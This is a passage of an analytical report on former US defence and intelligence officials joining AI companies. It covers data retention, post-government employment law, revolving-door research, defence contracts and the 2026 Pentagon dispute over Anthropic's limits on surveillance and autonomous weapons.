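Shorter retention protects users regardless of who sits on a company's board. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if users let it train models on them, so a warrant in 2031 could obtain conversations from 2026. Deleting them sooner would leave the lab with less training data and make it harder to investigate users who misuse a model over several months. Agencies and courts can also delay deletion. Under OpenAI's rules, an agency seeking a warrant can have existing data preserved for 90 days, and then for another 90. In 2025 a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted several months.

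Better transparency reports would address the main gap in the evidence, the lack of data on voluntary disclosure. A lab could publish how often it contacts an agency first, which agencies it contacts, how many emergency requests it grants and how many demands it challenges in court. It could do this without new legislation if it left out classified requests. Companies would need an act of Congress to report exact numbers of secret demands instead of wide ranges. If OpenAI had published such figures since before June 2024, when Nakasone joined, researchers could at least have checked whether voluntary disclosure rose afterward, though they would still have had to allow for the growth in users.

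A duty to challenge overbroad demands would matter most under Section 702, where users cannot object because nobody tells them about the demand. Anthropic already says it challenges or rejects such demands, but a company can drop a policy when a case becomes expensive or when it wants a government contract. A lab could make the promise enforceable by writing it into its contracts with users. It could also have an outside lawyer with a security clearance review each secret directive, and require the board to record its reasons whenever it overrules that lawyer's advice to challenge one. Such challenges are slow and often fail, as Yahoo's did, but the unnamed company that went to the secret court in 2022 won.

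## Whether former officials bring contracts and influence over policy

A former official can be very valuable to an AI company without giving anyone access to users' data. Someone who ran the Army knows which offices are about to buy software and who makes the decisions, and those people will probably take their calls. US law restricts such contact for a year or two, but companies can use most of the knowledge immediately.

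### The rules on jobs after office

No general US law stops an official from joining an AI company the day after leaving government. The main restrictions are in 18 U.S.C. § 207, a criminal statute that limits former officials' contact with the government on a new employer's behalf. It sets a lifetime ban for matters that involved specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or a lawsuit, and that the official worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years if such a matter was only pending under the official's authority during their last year in office. Neither ban covers general policies.

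Senior officials, including all generals and admirals, also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not ask the agency where they last worked for any official action, even on something that came up after they left. For Cabinet secretaries the ban lasts two years and also covers requests to senior appointees in other agencies. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five if they broke the law wilfully.

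These bans apply to communications and appearances meant to influence an official. Apart from a narrow rule on trade and treaty negotiations, they don't restrict the advice a former official gives privately to an American employer.

Congress went further for the Pentagon in section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act. Officers with three or more stars, and civilians of similar rank, may not lobby the Defense Department for two years after leaving, according to Crowell & Moring's *Is the Revolving Door Sticking?* (2018). For one- and two-star officers the ban lasts one year. The most consequential change, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, was the limit on "behind-the-scenes" work. Former officials may not do research, planning or other background work that they intend, when they do it, for use in lobbying.

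Other rules deal with pay and job offers. Section 208 of Title 18 requires officials negotiating for a job to stay out of government decisions that affect the prospective employer's finances. Section 2104 of Title 41 bars some officials from taking pay from a contractor for one year. It applies to people who held certain positions, such as contracting officer or programme manager, on a contract worth more than $10 million, or who personally decided to award one. They can still work for a part of the company that makes different products.

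The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3073a* bars former intelligence officers who held the most sensitive posts from security-related work for foreign governments, or for organisations that those governments control or mainly fund. The ban lasts 30 months for most countries and is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. Offenders can go to prison for up to five years. An officer who joins an ordinary American AI lab after leaving the NSA, as Nakasone did, doesn't need a waiver under this law.

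### What Nakasone and Driscoll could do on their first day

| Restriction | Nakasone: left February 2024, joined June 2024 | Driscoll: left September 2026, joined November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking his former agency for any official action | Barred until about February 2025 | Barred until September 2027 |
| Lobbying the Defense Department, or preparing others to do so | Barred until about February 2026 | Barred until September 2028 |
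| Representing OpenAI on specific matters that were under his authority in his last year | Barred until about February 2026 | Barred until September 2028 |
| Representing OpenAI on specific matters he worked on himself | Barred for life | Barred for life |
| Taking OpenAI's pay | Allowed, unless he had a qualifying role in a large OpenAI contract | Allowed, on the same condition |
| Security work for foreign governments | Barred until about August 2026, if the NSA classed his post as sensitive | Probably outside the 30-month rule |

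The dates for Nakasone are based on the assumption that his military service ended when he gave up his command. Officers often take accumulated leave before they formally retire, and if he did, his dates would be weeks or months later.

On 13 June 2024 Nakasone could take his seat, accept a director's pay and vote on anything before the board. He could explain how the NSA chooses suppliers, as long as he disclosed no secrets and was not preparing anyone to lobby. He could not call his successor at the NSA to ask for a contract. In an example from a U.S. Army ethics guide, an Army general who retires after two years at the Defense Intelligence Agency faces a one-year ban on such contact with that agency and the Army. By the same reasoning, Nakasone's ban covered the NSA, the Army and Cyber Command. He could immediately approach other parts of the government, such as the Commerce Department,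 on matters unrelated to defence.

Nakasone was also free to lobby Congress. The bans in section 207 that apply to former executive officials cover executive agencies and courts, and section 1045 covers lobbying of executive officials. He could have urged senators to vote against an AI bill on his first day at OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that he did.

On 2 November 2026, Driscoll was under a broader restriction than most senior Pentagon officials. Their cooling-off period covers only their own service or agency, but that limit does not apply to officials on the top pay scale, which includes the Army secretary. He therefore may not ask the Navy or the Air Force for anything either. He is not subject to the two-year version of the ban, which, according to the Army guide, applies within the Pentagon only to the secretary of defense.

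He could immediately start the internal part of his job, teaching OpenAI's staff what armies need. The lifetime ban does not prevent him from promoting the commercial software he championed as secretary, because that was a general policy, not a contract with a named company. But if the Army was negotiating a deal with OpenAI during his last year, he may not argue for it before any federal agency until September 2028.

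OpenAI also wants him to work with leaders "across governments", especially American allies. The cooling-off rules don't stop him from selling to a foreign defence ministry, although for a year he may not help a foreign government influence US officials. Focusing on allies therefore avoids most of the legal limits on him, but that may be a coincidence, since allied governments are also a large market.

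Former legislators face different rules. Under the U.S. Code, a former senator may not lobby Congress for two years but has no equivalent cooling-off period for executive agencies. Jon Tester left the Senate in January 2025 and joined Anthropic's advisory council that August. He could lobby the Pentagon, whose budget he had overseen, as soon as he joined, though he could not lobby Congress until January 2027.

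### Advice behind the scenes

Suppose that in early 2027 the Army wants a tool to help its staff plan supply movements. Driscoll may legally tell OpenAI's engineers how Army planners work and why earlier software annoyed them. If he edits the slides that a colleague will use to pitch the tool to a general, he probably breaks section 1045. If he mentions in a routine briefing which general cares most about supplies, and the colleague calls that general a week later, whether he broke the law depends on what he intended when he said it, which an investigator would struggle to prove.

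Section 1045 also relies on definitions in federal lobbying law, which has many exceptions. When an official asks a former colleague for specific information, a written answer often does not count as a lobbying contact. When the restriction was new, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) observed that former senior officials would not have to sit idle because "plenty is still permitted".

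Nakasone's board seat created a difficulty because directors discuss strategy, and a strategy for defence sales eventually leads to meetings with defence officials. In 2024, it would probably have been lawful for him to discuss in general terms whether to enter the market, but not to rehearse a pitch to Cyber Command. OpenAI has not said whether he recused himself from any discussions during his restricted period.

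### What research on the revolving door has found

*The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) examined the corporate ties of every Senate-confirmed Defense Department appointee under six administrations. When the government announced that someone from a company was taking a Pentagon post, the company's shares rose more than market movements would predict. The effect was larger for top posts and for appointments that investors had not expected. Close competitors' shares showed no such effect. Shares also rose when companies announced that they were hiring former officials, the move that Nakasone and Driscoll made.

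Share prices reflect what investors expect, which could be better management as easily as favours. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured the value of contacts more directly by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell immediately by 24% and did not recover. The lobbyist still knew as much about tax or defence policy and had lost only the connection, so expertise cannot explain the fall. The fall was larger when the senator had been more powerful.

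In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi found that lobbyists tend to follow the politicians they know, changing subjects when those politicians move to a new committee. This suggests that lobbyists don't mainly sell knowledge of a subject. Expertise still matters, since they also found a group of specialists whom politicians of both parties consulted, but connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did.

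Studies of how officials behave before they leave have also produced mixed results. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Lawyers who later moved to private firms had generally been tougher in their government cases, which is consistent with wanting to advertise their skill. The results were less reassuring for some groups, including lawyers based in Washington. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient to firms that might have hired them but didn't. The difference may arise partly because examiners decide many small cases with little publicity, whereas lawyers who lose in court do so in public.

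The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) that 14 of the largest defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials of the Pentagon in 2019. The count includes people who had left the department within about the previous five years, but it does not show what they worked on or whether they won any business. According to a Department of Defense rulemaking notice, a 2008 GAO report found that contractors significantly under-reported how many such people they employed.

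These findings may not hold for AI labs. A company that builds submarines has one main customer, so a good relationship with the Navy affects most of its income. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mainly to businesses and the public. Until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, neither had a share price for researchers to study. The studies of lobbyists followed people whose job was to contact politicians, while Nakasone has a board seat and Driscoll has, at least officially, an advisory post.

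But the effect could also be larger in AI. An arms maker usually competes to meet a requirement that the military has written down. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said that the government did not yet know what it needed from AI, so a trusted adviser could help shape the requirement. If OpenAI's advice led an agency to ask for something that OpenAI's models happened to do best, the company could win the contract without any favouritism in the final choice.

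### Contracts at the AI labs

Intelligence Online reported in November 2026 that AI companies were recruiting former agency chiefs who could secure public contracts and reassure the administration. It described contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as a lifeline when the companies' market values were at risk of falling. Gwanhoo Lee, the academic whom Rogelberg interviewed, also saw a commercial motive in Driscoll's appointment. Both accounts are plausible, and a company that creates a post for national security modernization presumably hopes to sell modernization work. But both are outsiders' judgements about motive, and neither identifies a contract that a former official won.

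OpenAI's known defence work grew after Nakasone joined. It formed its partnership with Anduril in December 2024. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. On its own, this sequence suggests that appointing a general helps a company win defence work.

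The Pentagon's other contracts make that less convincing. In July 2025 the same office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. Anthropic did not name its advisory council until the following month, and it had been offering its models to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon since November 2024. xAI had connections through its owner, Elon Musk, who had recently spent several months as an adviser to President Trump, but it had announced no appointment comparable to Nakasone's. Four companies with very different links to the government received the same maximum within about a month, which suggests that the Pentagon wanted access to all the leading models.

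OpenAI did not depend on defence work to survive in 2025. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's contract, and the $200 million ceiling was the most it could spend. That same month, OpenAI said it was on course for $10 billion in yearly revenue, so even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of that. Defence work may have become more important since then, and it can bring in other customers who regard military approval as a sign of quality.

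Several things could have led to both the appointment and the contracts. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses before Nakasone joined its board, so its managers may already have decided to seek defence work and then looked for a director who understood it. Its models were also improving quickly, which made them more useful to every customer, and the Pentagon's demand for AI was rising. In each case, OpenAI might have won the same contracts at the same time without Nakasone.

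A better test would compare agencies. Driscoll knows the Army far better than the Navy. If his contacts matter, OpenAI's sales to the Army should grow faster than its sales to the Navy once his restrictions end in 2028, and perhaps sooner if private advice is valuable. For Nakasone, a researcher could compare the NSA with an intelligence agency where he never served. Public spending records would not be enough, because agencies often buy AI through cloud companies and other contractors, and some contracts are secret. GAO could examine many of the nonpublic records if Congress asked.

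### National-security arguments against regulation

Influence over the rules could be worth more to a lab than any single contract. In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", as Abiri recounts. OpenAI also asked the federal government to shield AI companies from the growing number of state laws.

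Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race with China. The Senate removed the ban from the bill.

Abiri calls this kind of argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a country which drops its rules gains a lasting lead, that the rules were slowing it down considerably, and that the lead makes it safer overall. He rejects all three. On the second, he argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he cites comes from environmental regulation. The companies can reasonably reply that fifty sets of state rules could be expensive to follow even if one good national law would not be, and Abiri's examples don't fully answer that.

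Former security officials could make such arguments more persuasive. A senator may discount a warning about China from a company that wants fewer rules, but take it more seriously from a retired general who has read the intelligence. The general cannot reveal the secret evidence, so listeners must trust his judgement, and they may forget that he now has a duty to the company. The cooling-off rules help little because they do not stop him from speaking to Congress or giving public talks.

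Nobody has shown that Nakasone or any other former intelligence official wrote or shaped OpenAI's submission. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, is a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House. Companies also used the same argument about China long before they had generals on their boards. Anthropic cited national security in its March 2025 submission too, but to argue for tighter controls on chip exports and for government testing of powerful models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban on state regulation that June. Labs can therefore use the Chinese threat to argue for stricter or looser rules, and their choice seems to depend more on their strategy than on how many former officials they employ.

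Former policy officials may have more direct influence on AI law than former intelligence officers. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) notes that Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. These people know how a White House plan becomes an agency's instructions, which few intelligence officers have needed to learn.

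### Changing the rules

The Pentagon wants to loosen section 1045. Its proposal to Congress for the 2027 defence authorisation act would narrow the two-year lobbying ban to the service or office where the person used to work and end the ban on behind-the-scenes work, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*. The department says the present rules may cut it off from former staff's expertise and make it harder to recruit and keep people, and that the ban on behind-the-scenes work is difficult to enforce. Congress rejected a similar request in 2020.

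If the change became law and applied to people who had already left, Driscoll could immediately help OpenAI prepare pitches to the Army. After September 2027, when his one-year ban ends, he could also lobby the Navy and the Air Force in person. In September 2026 the two chambers were about to negotiate the final bill, POGO reported. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor.

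IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, supports part of the department's case. In a study of several ethics rules, it found section 1045 the most problematic, arguing that the limit on background work has little to do with preventing improper influence and that the ban covers officials outside the Pentagon whom the person may never have met. Scott Amey of POGO disagrees, and told Responsible Statecraft that without the limit, companies could more easily get contracts through connections rather than good work. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that many of the Pentagon's current leaders came from industry and could benefit from the change.

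Both sides have a point, because background work includes very different things. OpenAI may build a better product when Driscoll explains how soldiers use software, but only OpenAI gains when he tells a salesperson which general to win over. A narrower rule could allow technical advice and forbid help with a particular bid. It would also be easier to check, because bids leave dated documents.

Other reformers want longer bans. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, which the Florida congressman Cory Mills proposed in August 2025, would lengthen the one-year contact ban for senior defence leaders. A longer ban would make their personal contacts less useful, because more of those contacts would have retired or changed jobs by the time it ended. It would not restrict private advice, which officially makes up most of Driscoll's job.

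Publishing ethics opinions would cost less. Since 2008, many senior Pentagon officials have had to ask for a written opinion on their restrictions before taking pay from a defence contractor. The department must keep these opinions in a central database for at least five years, POGO notes, though the Pentagon's inspector general has found problems with its record-keeping. OpenAI was already a Pentagon contractor when it hired Driscoll, so he probably needed an opinion. If the department published it, outsiders would know which offices he may not approach, and rival companies would have a reason to report him if he did. The published version could omit classified details and his home address. But it would not reveal what he says in private meetings.

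Recusal works best for people who still have a government job. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, remained a senior technical adviser in the Commerce Department, Financial News reported. He agreed to stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including tests of its models. Whether that is enough depends on how broadly officials interpret the agreement. For example, a test of Anthropic's newest model is not about OpenAI, but OpenAI could profit from the result, and a standard for the whole industry would affect OpenAI as much as any other company.

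Britain examines such jobs before they start. For many years, former ministers and senior civil servants had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which published its advice once they took the job. When Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, the committee said he should not lobby the British government for them until two years after he left office. It also said he should not advise them on bids for government contracts, which is much the same private help that section 1045 covers.

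The committee could not punish people who ignored it, and critics had called it toothless for years. The government abolished it that same month. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those involving senior civil servants. Former ministers who seriously break the rules can now be asked to repay their severance money, which is a small deterrent for someone earning an AI company salary. The American system has the opposite weakness, since violators can face prison but the public learns almost nothing about individual cases. Congress could combine published conditions with legal penalties.

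The main objection to strict rules is that able people will refuse to serve. There is some evidence that officials care about their freedom to leave. The one-year contact ban for civil servants begins at a certain salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusual number of federal employees paid just below it. In agencies with broad powers to regulate well-paying industries, they estimated that about a third of regulators gave up roughly 5% of their potential pay to avoid the ban. Those regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

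Supporters of looser rules can cite this as proof that restrictions harm officials, who might otherwise have taken more senior posts. Critics can answer that the public should worry about precisely those people who accept lower pay to protect a future job in industry. The study cannot show how many talented people never applied because of the restrictions. AI companies pay several times what the government does, so a two-year limit on lobbying is unlikely to be the main reason an engineer turns down a government job. The limit may matter more to a general near retirement, whose next employer is paying partly for contacts. Publishing an ethics letter would not add to the restrictions on either of them.

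## Whether former officials tie companies to the government: the 2026 Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Both companies had recruited former security officials, so the dispute is the closest thing to a test of whether such officials make a company comply with the government or protect it when it refuses.

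### The terms Anthropic would not accept

Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work. Until early 2026 its Claude models were the only AI that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in one of the lawsuits that followed, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. The Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top secret projects. The company's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human oversight. Anthropic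 could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or alter a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, though better models could remove that objection. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough without new laws.

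The Pentagon answered that the military, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations to carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An episode in January also alarmed him. Michael said on a podcast, summarised by Fortune (2026), that after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's AI. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. A commander could still reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that asks such questions.

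The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February.

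### The blacklisting and OpenAI's agreement

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have prevented a company that made military uniforms from using Claude even to draft invoices.

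Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo from two days before, which described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat.

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks hours after Hegseth's announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026). These look like the limits Anthropic had wanted. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, who signed a letter in Anthropic's defence, noted that OpenAI claimed to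 have obtained all of them and more.

The difference may be in how the limits relate to existing law. Altman said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on surveillance and the use of force and "reflects them in law and policy", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. The Pentagon has little reason to object to a limit that repeats the law, but such a limit would not have satisfied Amodei, who thought surveillance law was out of date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) doubted that OpenAI's exact wording would be enough for Anthropic. Without the full contract, outsiders cannot compare the terms clause by clause.

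Some OpenAI staff had taken Anthropic's side before the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter on 26 February accusing the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". After OpenAI signed the deal, current and former employees criticised it on social media, and many users deleted ChatGPT from their phones. By 2 March Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, according to ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*.

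OpenAI announced an amendment that night. The Information reported that the new wording prohibited using commercially obtained data for domestic surveillance. Altman also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI had changed its terms within about three days. The timing suggests that its employees and customers influenced the change more than anyone on its board did, though a director could have pressed for it in private.

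### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws, a 2010 statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The courts reached opposite results.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
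| Court | Federal district court, northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

In California, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Her ruling covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors as well as the formal designation. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated after both the order and the ban. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and were arguing mainly that the government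 could not trust Anthropic. Lin also noted that the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

Thayer (2026) argued the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He works for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, but Thayer thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

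The appeals court in Washington largely accepted that reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". But motive did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

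Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk designation. If she is right, the ruling gives every lab a reason to comply, whether or not former officials sit on its board.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because the full court had reversed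 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

The government has not treated Anthropic consistently. The NSA and NASA began using Mythos around April, according to news reports that Lin cites. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved continued deliveries to the NSA, according to a New York Times report recounted in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The agency did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on its classified networks, while Mythos could run on older ones. The Commerce Department's brief suspension of foreigners' access in June was a separate restriction.

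The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a Pentagon agency was using the blacklisted company's model. By contrast, OpenAI, with a former NSA director on its board, had told the public that the NSA would not use its services under the February agreement.

### What the former officials did

Nakasone opposed the blacklisting of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. At a conference on 2 March, the day OpenAI amended its contract, he said that Anthropic was "not a supply chain risk" and that the country needed both companies to work with the government, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026). An agent of the current administration is unlikely to have said this, as is a director who cared only about OpenAI's sales. However, the remark did OpenAI little harm because it had already signed its agreement. OpenAI also had its own reason to oppose the blacklisting, since the government could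 blacklist it too.

Nakasone's other comments that day were closer to the Pentagon's view. He said that surveillance must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders, and that the public needed to trust the agencies to follow the law. Amodei had complained that the law itself was out of date. Nakasone did say that legislators should think harder about how to monitor military uses of AI. He doesn't seem to have said in public whether he supported OpenAI's agreement, and there is no public evidence that he helped negotiate or amend it.

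Katrina Mulligan is the former official with a reported role in OpenAI's deal. According to The Information, she joined Altman and the researcher Boaz Barak in explaining the agreement to worried colleagues. She therefore advocated for the deal inside the company, but this does not show that she shaped its terms.

Many intelligence and defence veterans with no announced post at either company supported Anthropic. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a letter to Congress on 5 March with 34 others, including former secretaries of the Navy and the Air Force. The letter, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), called the use of the designation against an American company "a profound departure from its intended purpose". It also said that Anthropic's two limits had broad public support, and asked Congress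 to write rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hayden led the NSA when it began collecting Americans' communications data without warrants after the 2001 attacks, so a career in surveillance does not reliably predict what someone will later say about it.

Other former officials filed briefs in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Leon Panetta, a former head of both the CIA and the Pentagon, joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in filing a brief for Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026) reports that a group of former military service secretaries argued that threatening companies for reasons unrelated to national security was dangerous and unprecedented. A third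 brief came from former senior national security officials, including John Bellinger, a legal adviser at the White House and the State Department under George W. Bush. The Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) quotes that brief's central claim, that the designation was "punishment, not agency process".

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration policy official, also signed a brief supporting Anthropic, four months before he joined OpenAI. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer.

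The public record contains much less from the members of Anthropic's own advisory council. None of the eleven signed the letter to Congress or appears among the signatories whom the Society for the Rule of Law names. Neither Jon Tester nor Richard Fontaine appears to have commented publicly. The closest thing to a statement came from Paul Scharre, a deputy at Fontaine's think tank, who told a panel on 10 March that the dispute would harm both sides, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Scharre has no announced role at Anthropic, and his views are not necessarily Fontaine's. Another panellist, the retired general Jack Shanahan, had also criticised the Pentagon, but he is not the Patrick Shanahan who sits on the council.

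Judge Lin's account of the negotiations mentions Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but no council member. Reporters identified investors, not council members, as people who might repair the relationship. Axios pointed to Brad Gerstner, who advises Amodei, whose firm owns part of Anthropic, and who helped design Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children. There is no public sign that council members did anything, though they may have made calls or advised Amodei in private. They could have had good reasons to stay quiet in public, such as confidentiality agreements or clients who deal with the Pentagon.

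### Obedience and protection

Anthropic had eleven advisers on its council and still refused a direct demand from the defense secretary, which is evidence against the idea that former officials make a company obedient. It later told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

A milder version of the theory could still be true. Anthropic conceded most of what the Pentagon asked for, and advisers with long government careers may have encouraged it to. But two other facts explain the concessions at least as well. The company wanted to keep a large customer, and it had been supplying intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, before the council existed.

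OpenAI's quick agreement looks more like obedience, but most suppliers accept a large customer's terms, whether or not they have a general on the board. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of its competitors had raised the same concerns, and those competitors include xAI, which has announced no appointment like Nakasone's. OpenAI also said it had obtained limits in return, and then tightened them when its own staff objected.

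The dispute gives less support to the theory that former officials protect a company. When Anthropic announced the council in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described it as a way of "locking in its place" in the national security market. Six months later, the government was trying to remove the company from that market. Council members such as Patrick Shanahan and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who had both held senior posts in Trump's first term, should have been able to reach the administration, but any attempt they made to prevent the designation failed.

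Anthropic's relationship with the government partly recovered. The NSA kept using its models, reportedly because Mythos was very capable and ran on chips the agency already owned, and Amodei had what the company called constructive talks at the White House in April. A supporter of the protection theory could instead credit quiet work by Dave Luber and David Cohen, the council's veterans of the NSA and the CIA. But a model that an agency badly needs probably protects a company more than an adviser who used to work there.

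### Why one dispute cannot settle the question

A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, especially when they differ in much more than their advisers. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic around a concern for AI safety, and he told the Pentagon that giving up the two limits would contradict the company's values. He might have refused whatever the council said, and Altman might have signed without Nakasone.

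The former officials also held different kinds of posts. Anthropic's council has no vote, so the company's refusal shows at most that advisers cannot force a decision on a determined chief executive. Fontaine also helps choose Anthropic's directors as a trustee, but trustees do not negotiate contracts. Nakasone, as a director, could have voted on OpenAI's agreement if the board considered it, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The case therefore provides little evidence about directors' influence, which was Snowden's original concern.

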